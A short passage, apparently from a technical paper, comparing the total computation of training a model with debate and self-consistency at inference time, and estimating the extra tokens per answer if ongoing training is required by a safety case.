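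On that figure, training uses less computation in total than debate after about 15,000 questions, and less than self-consistency with six answers per question after about 31,000. This assumes that all the methods are equally accurate and ignores the computation needed to update the model. Even if including that tripled the computation for training, a widely used model would soon save more than training had used, but someone with a few hundred questions would do better to generate extra answers.

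The token overhead returns if the developer has to keep training the model while it is in use, as the safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires. A new training run of the same size after every 100,000 answers would use another 776 tokens per answer, more than the answer itself contains.
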